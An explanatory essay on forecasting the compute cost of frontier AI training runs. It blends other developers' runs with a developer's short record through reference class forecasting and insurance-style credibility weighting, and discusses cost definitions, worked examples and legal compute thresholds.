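# Forecasting the cost of a frontier AI training run from other developers' runs and a developer's short record

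## The forecasting problem and its basic terms

The cost of a frontier AI training run is what a developer spends on computing to produce one of its leading models. A developer has usually completed only a few such runs, most of them much larger than the one before. Other developers' runs provide more data, but those developers bought different chips, paid different prices and trained their models differently. A forecaster therefore needs a rule for combining the developer's own few runs with the larger but less relevant set from other developers. Actuaries use such rules to set insurance prices for customers with only a few years of claims.

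Developers need training-cost forecasts to set budgets. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors need the forecasts because the largest labs now plan infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Regulators need them where legal duties depend on the size of a run.

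### What a training run is

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes trillions of fragments of text, and each batch shifts the parameters towards better predictions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

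A *final training run* covers both stages and ends with the model the developer releases. It excludes experiments and abandoned runs. A *flagship run* is the final training run of a developer's largest model in a generation.

Counting both stages of training matters more than it used to. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. A forecaster could ignore the rest then, but reinforcement learning and related methods can now use a significant amount of compute. They also let a developer improve its products without better pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A count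 of releases can therefore overstate how many large pretraining runs a developer has done.

### Chips, hours and FLOP

Developers train on many processors at once. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its model Llama 3 405B, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One chip working for one hour is a *chip-hour*. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures the computing a run used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula that links them:

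C = N × L × H × U

Total FLOP, C, is the product of the number of chips N, the duration L in seconds, the peak speed H of one chip in FLOP per second, and the utilization U, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, C is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

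A forecaster mostly uses the formula in reverse, working from the planned compute to the chip-hours needed. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s and expects 40 percent utilization. Each chip-hour then delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run needs about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs $140 million, though price per chip-hour is only one way to define cost. If utilization turns out to be 20 percent, both the chip-hours and the cost double.

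Errors of that size are quite possible. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilization for large runs. The small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reached 56 percent on 128 H100s. Pretraining in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) averaged 21 percent in steady operation and 18 percent when the slow periods after restarts were included.

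Interruptions also make a training run take longer. The main run of the 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) performed 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. On 4,096 chips, that would take 61 days. The developers give about 90 days as a realistic figure for that many chips, including overheads.

EU law already requires some developers to forecast training compute, which is part of this problem. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute to within 30 percent before large-scale pretraining starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds that threshold.

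### Why a developer completes few flagship runs

The main reason is the price of the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the chips, servers and networking behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the run itself cost only about $40 million in energy and hardware depreciation. A developer needs access to the whole cluster for even one run, and few could afford several clusters at once.

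Training also uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. A source told Axios for *AI's compute wars* (2026) that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. A large run follows a long series of smaller experiments. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher explains that these experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

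Waiting for more runs does not help much, because the costs of older runs become outdated. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. At that pace, a typical run costs almost six times as much as one from two years earlier, so a forecaster can learn little from the earlier run's cost without adjusting it for the date.

The problem is to forecast the cost and finishing date of a developer's next flagship run from two sets of runs. The *reference class* is other developers' runs, with their dates and estimated costs. The *developer record* is the developer's own three or four previous runs, with their dates and costs. Each forecast should be a probability distribution, because someone setting a budget needs to know the chance that the run will cost twice the best guess, as well as the best guess itself.

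### Logarithms, variance, priors and intervals

Errors in a cost estimate multiply because cost is chip-hours times the price per chip-hour, and chip-hours are themselves calculated by multiplying and dividing. If a run takes 50 percent more chip-hours than planned, at a price 20 percent above plan, it costs 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times the planned amount. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. In base 10, the logarithms of 1.5 and 1.2 are about 0.18 and 0.08, and their sum, 0.26, is the logarithm of 1.8.

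Published uncertainties are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues expect the true cost to lie between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate. For the $40 million estimate for GPT-4, that range is $12 million to $160 million, which extends $28 million below the estimate and $120 million above it. In base-10 logarithms, the two distances are nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.60. Epoch AI likewise rates the entries in its database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, which are steps of half a unit on the logarithmic scale.

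The *reference trend* is the typical cost of a run at a given date. A run's *deviation from trend* is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its cost to the trend. If the trend is $100 million and a developer has one run at $200 million and another at $50 million, their deviations are 0.3 and −0.3. These average to zero because one run cost double the trend and the other cost half. Averaging the dollar costs would give $125 million, wrongly suggesting that the developer spends more than is typical.

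*Variance* measures how widely numbers scatter. Suppose a developer's three runs had deviations of 0.2, 0.0 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.2, and their squared distances from it are 0, 0.04 and 0.04. To correct for calculating the mean from the same three numbers, we divide the sum, 0.08, by two rather than three, which gives a variance of 0.04. Its square root, 0.2, is the standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the deviations.

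A *prior* is the probability distribution a forecaster holds before using certain evidence. Here that evidence is the developer's own record, so the prior comes from other developers' runs. It is therefore already informed by a good deal of data.

A *90% interval* is a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. For a bell-shaped distribution, it extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. For example, if a prior is centred on $100 million with a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, the interval extends 0.49 each way. That is a factor of 3.1, which gives a range of about $32 million to $310 million. The $100 million is the median, so the cost is equally likely to be higher or lower. The mean is higher, about $127 million, because the expensive outcomes lie further from the median in dollars than the inexpensive ones. A finance department should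 use the mean when adding up the costs of several runs.

Cottier and colleagues report that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. That interval expresses uncertainty about the growth rate. An interval for the cost of any single run would be far wider, because that cost can be well above or below the trend even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly.

### Why neither source is enough

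Suppose the next run is forecast only from the developer's three deviations of 0.2, 0.0 and 0.4. The multiplier of 1.645 is too small here, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread as well as of the mean. The standard correction, Student's t distribution, raises it to 2.92, and a further adjustment allows for error in the mean. The 90% interval then covers deviations from −0.47 to 0.87. With the trend at $100 million, that is $34 million to $750 million, a wider range than the illustrative prior gave without any of the developer's own runs. A fourth run with the same scatter would narrow the error from a factor of 4.7 each way to about 3.4. This calculation still depends on other developers' runs, since the trend comes from them.

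The reference class has a different weakness, which is that it can place the trend fairly well but can't show whether a given developer tends to fall above or below it. In the 41 frontier models that Cottier and colleagues analysed, a straight trend line accounts for 58 percent of the variance in the logarithm of cost. The remaining 42 percent combines lasting differences between developers, variation among each developer's own runs, and error in the estimates. Only the lasting differences would help to predict a particular developer's next run, and the trend line cannot separate them from the rest.

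Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that such differences exist. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who knew only the industry's largest runs would have guessed too high for most of these models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing used for Claude. He added that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data. The evidence is weaker for flagship runs, which are the ones at issue here, because the disclosure covers only "most" models and the largest may have used more, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong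 noted under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

### The same problem in insurance

Insurers face this choice whenever a customer has a short history. A delivery firm might have claims of $0, $9,000 and $3,000 over three years, an average of $4,000 a year, while similar firms average $2,000. An insurer that based the premium on $4,000 would be assuming that one bad year reflects a lasting risk, while one that used $2,000 would be ignoring the possibility that the firm's drivers are worse than most.

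Actuaries set a rate between the customer's own average and the rate for the customer's class. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the customer's average a weight between 0 and 1 and the class rate the remainder. The weight is near 1 for a customer whose losses are stable from year to year and near 0 for one whose losses swing widely. It also depends on how much customers within the class differ from one another. If they all had the same underlying risk, the class rate would suit everyone and the firm's own three years of losses would add only noise.

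For training runs, the developer takes the place of the customer, and the deviation from trend takes the place of a year's claims. Using deviations corrects for the most obvious difference, that run costs multiply from year to year while a delivery firm's claims stay on roughly the same scale. Other differences remain. An insurer knows what it paid on each claim and may have thousands of customers in a class, whereas the cost forecaster has a few dozen runs and mostly outside estimates of what they cost. An insurer setting a premium mainly needs the expected loss, while a developer deciding how much money to raise needs the whole distribution, especially its expensive end.

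## What counts as the cost of a training run

Two published costs for the same training run can differ tenfold and both be right, because they include different things. People use "training cost" to mean four different quantities.

*Hardware purchase cost* is the price of the whole cluster:

purchase cost = installed price per chip × number of chips

The installed price covers the chip and its share of the servers and networking. A run occupies the cluster for only a few months, so *amortized cost* charges it for the value the hardware loses in that time, plus electricity:

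amortized cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × yearly rate of loss + energy

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, turns chip-hours into chip-years. *Rental-equivalent cost* ignores who owns the chips and prices every hour at the market rate:

rental-equivalent cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

*Development cost* is the broadest of the four:

development cost = final run + experiments and failed runs + data + staff

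The computing in that last sum can be priced at amortized or rental rates, so a development cost means little unless its author says which rate was used.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Cottier and colleagues calculated their amortized costs using a collection of 142 hardware prices. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, has enough published detail to illustrate their method. The BigScience research collaboration trained the model on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, using about 1.16 million chip-hours.

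An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server cost 1.66 times as much as eight separate chips. Networking makes up about 19 percent of a cluster's total cost, which multiplies the cost per chip by another 1.23. The installed price is therefore about $30,600 per chip, which puts the purchase cost of BLOOM's cluster at about $11.8 million.

Next comes depreciation. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which takes 28 percent off its value every twelve months. If BLOOM's chips had been on the market for 18 months when training began, each was worth about $18,900. The run used 133 chip-years. The yearly rate of loss in the formula is 0.14 × ln 10, or 0.32, and the product of the three numbers is about $0.8 million. (The rate is 0.32 rather than 0.28 because the formula applies the rate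 of loss on the first day to the whole run. For a run of four months, that overstates the loss by about 5 percent.)

Energy is the last component. Its cost is the chip-hours multiplied by the hardware's rated power, the average fraction of that power it draws (75 percent for GPUs), and the price of electricity, plus 10 to 25 percent for cooling and power distribution. Energy adds less than a tenth to the cost of a run in most cases. Cottier and colleagues give two estimates for BLOOM, $0.8 million in one passage and $0.9 million in another.

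Their rental-equivalent estimate is $1.99 million, or $1.71 per chip-hour. The best available figure for development cost is a grant of about $3 million, which covered computing, including experiments, but not staff. The final run used only 37 percent of the project's energy, so most of the computing was used for something other than training the model BigScience set out to build.

Cottier and colleagues published purchase and amortized costs for GPT-4 but no rental figure. Rental-equivalent costs were about twice the amortized ones on average, which suggests a rental cost of roughly $80 million for GPT-4. They estimated that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development cost in the four models for which they estimated this share, so the total with staff and energy was probably between $140 million and $190 million.

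| Quantity | BLOOM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | $0.8–0.9 million | $40 million |
| Rental-equivalent cost | $2.0 million | about $80 million (from the average ratio) |
| Development cost | about $3 million, without staff | about $140–190 million |
| Hardware purchase cost | $11.8 million | $800 million |

The highest cost figure is about 14 times the lowest for BLOOM and 20 times the lowest for GPT-4. Purchase cost is much higher than the other figures because it includes the full price of a cluster that can still be used after the run. BLOOM's chips kept about nine-tenths of their initial value after its four-month run.

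Across the frontier models in the study, chips accounted for 44 percent of amortized cost on average, the rest of the server for 29 percent, networking for 17 percent and energy for 9 percent. The shares for servers, networking and energy are lower in the paper's abstract because they are percentages of a development cost that includes research staff. Staff compensation, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of that larger total.

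Some of these inputs are guesses. Google does not sell its training chips, called TPUs, so there is no price to look up. Cottier and colleagues took a midpoint between an estimate of what a TPU costs to make, about $2,200 to $2,700, and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, about $10,000 to $12,000, which gave close to $5,000 for every generation. The TPU price matters for a reference class because 19 of the 41 frontier runs in the main analysis used TPUs. The depreciation rate matters less. Lowering it to 0.10 cut the estimates by 15 percent on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10 percent. The method also leaves out data center buildings, interest on loans and the cost of acquiring training data.

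Only two models' estimates could be compared with what developers paid. BLOOM's share of its grant came to about $1.2 million, between the amortized and rental estimates. Meta's OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million at rental prices and $0.7 million amortized. The amortized estimate was closer for BLOOM and the rental estimate was closer for OPT-175B, but two models are too few to show whether either method is generally more accurate.

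Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, prefer amortized cost for frontier models because a rental price overstates the cost to a developer that owns its hardware. But many developers don't own their hardware. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024 and paid cloud companies instead. For a developer in that position, the cost is the chip-hours used multiplied by the rate it negotiated, while the amortized figure measures the cloud company's costs.

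### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 with an unusually complete account of the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the remaining stages, including reinforcement learning. The total is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

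2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek's figure is a rental-equivalent cost, and its chip-hours are more certain than the hourly price applied to them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used the model's size and standard rules for how much data to train on to estimate that the run took about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10 percent of DeepSeek's count. Its dollar estimate was $2.9 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's, mostly because it assumed a lower price of about $1.16 per chip-hour.

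DeepSeek's figure for V3 became notorious because many people took it for the whole cost of the model. The company's report says the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation experiment removes one component of a design to measure how much it contributes). Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* therefore blames the public reaction for the misunderstanding. The calculation also omits salaries, and the cost table has no line for training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

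Including the excluded costs can raise the total several-fold. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. On that basis, V3's computing would have cost between $6.7 million and $22 million at the same $2 an hour. Buying the hardware would have cost even more. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 chips, and at the $30,600 per chip worked out above for BLOOM's older A100s, a cluster that size would cost $63 million, eleven times the headline figure.

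V3's $5.576 million is still one of the best data points available for a forecaster who needs the rental-equivalent cost of final runs, since outsiders usually have to infer the hours. But it can mislead when it is listed beside figures with a different scope. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts it in the same column as $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. The M1 figure covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, as the table's label says. It leaves out the cost of the existing model M1 started from and of that model's further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Anyone who copied the numbers without the label would conclude that M1 cost about a tenth as much as V3. The same table gives 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss but no dollar cost. This is easier to handle because the forecaster can apply a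 price. At $2 an hour, the run cost $4.2 million.

### Final runs as a share of research computing

Estimating training costs from a developer's accounts instead gives much larger numbers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development.

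| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 – H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

The OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for its last quarter were projected. According to Epoch AI, the reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years and doubled the research figure. If it had guessed three years, the total would have risen to $6 billion and the share would have fallen to 8 percent.

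The estimate for OpenAI's final runs, about $500 million, depends heavily on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's ranges for that run were 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and the high ends nearly $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the 9.6 percent figure is less precise than it looks.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the total costs are more reliable, but the costs of the final runs are less certain. Both companies published their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it to dollars using assumed utilization and rental prices. One video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost MiniMax between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall to 12.2 percent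 of MiniMax's total, close to the share at the other two companies. The article also gives two different ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, and cost is inversely proportional to utilization. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from other companies. If it also did research on its own machines, final runs were a smaller share than 12.3 percent.

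I would not lean on the differences between the companies, then, but the common finding is sturdier.

These shares imply that research computing was 4 to 10 times the cost of final runs, while Cottier and colleagues' multiple was 1.2 to 4. Part of the difference must be due to scope, because Cottier and colleagues estimated the computing behind one model, mainly from evidence on GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM. Denain and Wu counted computing across the whole company, including work that led to no release. Developers may also experiment more than they did in 2020 to 2022, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

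Dividing a company's total by the number of models it released does not give the cost of a training run. Epoch AI names four significant OpenAI models from the period: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o3 and Sora Turbo. Dividing $5 billion by four gives $1.25 billion each, but the final runs of all OpenAI's models together cost about $500 million. Even a corrected total would not divide evenly among the models. Epoch AI put the computing for the o-series, OpenAI's early reasoning models, at 1 to 30 percent of that for the models they were built on. A single experiment can also inform several models, and a company pays for a model's research some months before the release, often in a different financial year.

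Totals that cover more than research are even less useful. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. It could not separate staff costs from all other expenses in the remaining $2.9 billion.

A forecaster also cannot rely on a fixed ratio to estimate the cost of a final run from research spending. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but that its whole development probably used more, because OpenAI's research spending had grown from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. The cost of the final run therefore probably fell between those two models while the cost of development rose.

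### Cost definitions in legislation

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the bill text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, developers would have calculated that cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". A developer that owned its chips would have had to price them as if it rented them. According to Inside Global Tech, the dollar threshold would have risen with inflation, and a state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027 but not the dollar threshold.

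The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "compute cost" more fully, as the cost of computing for a model's final training run at average published US cloud prices when training began. A model counted as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million. A model trained to imitate a frontier model also counted if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act's obligations applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. None of these thresholds included experiments, salaries or hardware purchases. The act did not define "final training run", so it was unclear whether the term covered reinforcement learning.

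That wording never took effect. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), replacement wording had already been agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no cost test. It defines a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations alone, and it expressly counts reinforcement learning and other later training. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration for large developers has opened.

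Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces both changes to the law that California passed after SB 1047 failed. Illinois has taken the same approach. One bill there, SB 3444 (Illinois General Assembly), would have made a compute cost above $100 million enough by itself for a model to be covered, but the law described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* uses operations and revenue. In all three states, a developer therefore needs to forecast total FLOP to know whether a model will be covered, and a forecast in dollars is no longer enough.

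Whether a run met the abandoned tests could depend on the price of renting chips. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the previous section needed about 70 million H100 hours, which cost $140 million at $2 each. If the average rental price had been below about $1.42 when training began, the same run would have cost less than the $100 million threshold.

### One definition for the prior and the record

The reference prior and the developer record must use the same definition of cost. A forecaster compares the two by subtracting logarithms, so any difference in definition shifts the result and looks like a fact about the developer.

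Suppose a developer's three runs each had an amortized cost exactly on the reference trend, so their deviations are all zero. A forecaster who has only company accounts might treat all research computing as training and record ten times that cost for each run, which makes each deviation 1.0. The forecast is then about three times too high if the record gets half the weight, and close to ten times too high if it gets nearly all the weight. Recording purchase cost instead of amortized cost, at GPT-4's ratio between the two, would make each deviation 1.3. Even recording rental cost would add about 0.3, as much as the standard deviation of the illustrative prior.

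If all three runs in the record use the wrong definition of cost, their deviations rise by the same amount. Their variance stays at zero, so it doesn't reveal the error, and the developer looks like a consistently heavy spender. If only one run uses the wrong definition, the variance rises and the developer's spending looks erratic.

Converting between rental and amortized costs with an average ratio corrects some of the mismatch, but the ratio of rental to amortized cost varies, from about 2.1 for OPT-175B to between 2.2 and 2.5 for BLOOM. It is better to record chip-hours, chip type and dates for every run and calculate the cost from those. If the prior is built from Cottier and colleagues' amortized costs, this means amortizing the developer's own runs by the same method, even if the developer rents its chips and has the invoices. Once the prior and the developer's runs have been combined,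 the forecast can be converted into a rental bill or a hardware budget.

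## The reference prior: what other developers' runs predict

Governments that fund railways and dams often have to estimate a project's cost before anyone has designed it in detail. Many use *reference class forecasting*, in which the forecaster sets aside the details of the plan, chooses comparable finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution.

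The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea behind reference class forecasting in 1979. They argued that planners underestimate costs because they take an inside view, estimating from the parts of their own project and neglecting the record of others. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg helped turn the idea into a working method. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the UK government was the first in Europe to require it for publicly sponsored transport projects.

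For example, the British report *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) compared the final costs of 355 rail projects with the estimates at approval. Half of the projects overran by 19 percent or less, and 80 percent overran by 60 percent or less. A planner with an estimate of £500 million would therefore need £595 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £800 million for an 80 percent chance.

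Outsiders seldom know what a developer budgeted for a training run, so they can't measure its overrun against a budget as they can for a rail project. They can instead measure how far the run's cost deviates from the reference trend and treat that deviation as the overrun. Training runs scatter around the trend far more widely than rail projects scatter around their estimates, because the trend depends only on the date, while a rail estimate reflects the length of the line and the number of tunnels.

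### Tests of the method

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method on real projects with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. Monte Carlo simulation draws thousands of random combinations of component costs, while earned value management extrapolates from a project's spending and progress so far. Oxford Global Projects says the data cover 56 construction projects, but Cantarelli and colleagues say they come from a single project.

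Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, ranging from the whole sector to projects by the same company. They scored each method by its mean absolute percentage error, the average size of its errors as a percentage of the true figure. Reference class forecasting had the lowest error for both cost and time, and the narrowest class gave the most accurate cost forecasts. Reference class forecasting also scored best on stability, but that means little because the method makes one forecast before work starts and never revises it.

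Anyone forecasting training runs can't easily repeat the success of the narrowest class, because the equivalent class is the developer's own record, which contains only three or four runs. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam had the same problem in a study of 52 projects, which Cantarelli and colleagues summarize. Matching projects on more properties made the forecasts more accurate, but the results were less reliable because each class contained fewer projects.

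Other results are mixed. Among 420 Turkish public buildings, reference class forecasting was the most accurate method before design work, while regression did better once a detailed design existed. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no pressing reason to adopt reference class forecasting, since the road authority's existing forecasts were already good. A comparison involving 11 Australian water projects favoured a method that estimates the risk of each component separately, though the projects differed in type from those in the other samples. The favourable reviews also need some discounting, because Oxford Global Projects, which judges the method to be best practice, maintains a database that incorporates Flyvbjerg's.

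### Objections and replies

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and found substantial support for it, along with several objections. Critics such as Love and colleagues argue that complexity and honest error explain overruns better than optimism does, and some studies have found estimators to be too pessimistic. Another objection is that a sponsor who expects officials to add 40 percent to an estimate can game the method by submitting a lower one.

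Neither objection weakens a prior for training costs much. The prior contains no planner's estimate, so why planners err doesn't matter, and nobody can adjust an estimate in anticipation of the correction. Both objections would apply if a developer started from its own engineers' budget.

Choosing a class is a much more serious problem here. A broad class mixes unlike projects and a narrow one has too few members, so the forecaster has to use judgement to choose between them. Critics add that past projects can show how often familiar problems occur, but not how often new ones will. This affects training runs because their methods change so quickly. Runs from before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning contain no information about what a large reinforcement learning stage costs.

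Cantarelli and colleagues reply that most current criticism concerns how organizations apply the method rather than its core logic. That answer works for gaming, which independent reviewers can police, but less well for the choice of reference class, because the method can't produce a forecast until someone has made that choice. Researchers who have tried to measure similarity offer a better reply. They give more weight to the past projects that most resemble the new one, or use a statistical rule to exclude outliers. These refinements have had little testing on real projects.

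Several researchers have also used a reference class as a Bayesian prior and combined it with evidence about the project itself. Bordley found that the combination had a lower error than either source alone, and Kim and Reinschmidt reported more precise predictions from a similar approach. Both results support combining a prior with a developer's record, but the evidence is thin. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Bordley's test used simulated decisions, and Oxford Global Projects describes Kim and Reinschmidt's example as a hypothetical bridge.

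### Fitting the trend

Cottier and colleagues' data can be used to build a prior on training costs. They started with a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and appeared between October 2015 and December 2023. Their main analysis covers 41 of these, each among the ten largest models by training compute when it was released. Their earlier summary, from June 2024, included 45 models and found the same growth rate.

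The next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost:

log₁₀(trend at date t) = log₁₀(trend at date t₀) + 0.38 × (t − t₀)

The slope is 0.38 orders of magnitude per year, which is growth by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, each year. Its 90% interval is 0.29 to 0.47, which corresponds to 2.0-fold to 2.9-fold growth per year.

Over two years, the trend grows by a factor of 5.8 at the central rate, and by factors of 4.0 and 8.4 at the ends of the interval. If a typical run cost $17.4 million two years ago, the trend today is $100 million, with a range of about $70 million to $146 million. By the same calculation, a run that cost $20 million two years ago is equivalent to one costing $115 million today, so its deviation from trend is 0.06.

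The forecast also needs a starting cost. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023, to a cost of about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Applying the ends of the growth rate's interval to the same starting point gives $560 million and $2.3 billion. But GPT-4 was the most expensive run in their data, so these figures are forecasts for the most expensive run at that time. A prior for an ordinary frontier run should start from the fitted line, which passes through the middle of the runs.

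### How wide the prior should be

A single run can land far from the line, which leaves 42 percent of the variance in log cost unexplained. A forecaster can convert that share into a standard deviation, the typical scatter of runs around the line:

scatter ≈ slope × standard deviation of the dates × √(0.42 ÷ 0.58)

Dates spread evenly over eight years have a standard deviation of 2.3 years, which gives a scatter of about 0.74. The scatter would be somewhat smaller if the runs cluster in time, so 0.7 is a reasonable round figure. With a scatter of 0.7, a 90% interval around $100 million extends from $7 million to $1.4 billion.

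Some of this scatter comes from errors in the cost estimates rather than from real differences in cost. The published error ranges, 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for GPU runs and 0.2 to 5 times for TPU runs, correspond to standard deviations of about 0.34 and 0.42. Averaged over the 22 GPU runs and 19 TPU runs, the variance from estimation error is about 0.15. Subtracting this from the total variance of 0.49 (0.7 squared) leaves a variance of 0.34 for true costs, or a standard deviation of about 0.6. This correction probably subtracts too much, because some errors, such as a wrong price for every TPU, move many runs together and add less to the scatter.

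With a standard deviation of 0.6, the 90% interval is $10 million to $970 million. The earlier illustrative prior, with a standard deviation of 0.3, is much tighter than these data support. It would suit a forecaster with good reason to think that a narrower class, such as flagship runs by similar companies, varies half as much.

Uncertainty about the growth rate matters less at first, but it grows with distance from the middle of the data, around 2020, because a fitted line pivots about its centre. By the start of 2027, seven years later, an error of 0.09 a year amounts to 0.63, a factor of more than four each way in the trend itself. Including it widens the interval for a single run from a factor of about 10 each way to about 15. Adding runs from 2024 onwards would move the centre of the data closer to the forecast date and remove much of this error. It would also test the calculation's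 assumption that growth has stayed on the same line.

### How the method and the class change the growth rate

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) had found faster growth, about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. Over five years, that rate multiplies costs by 316, compared with 80 at 2.4-fold a year, so the choice of study shifts the centre of a five-year prior by a factor of four.

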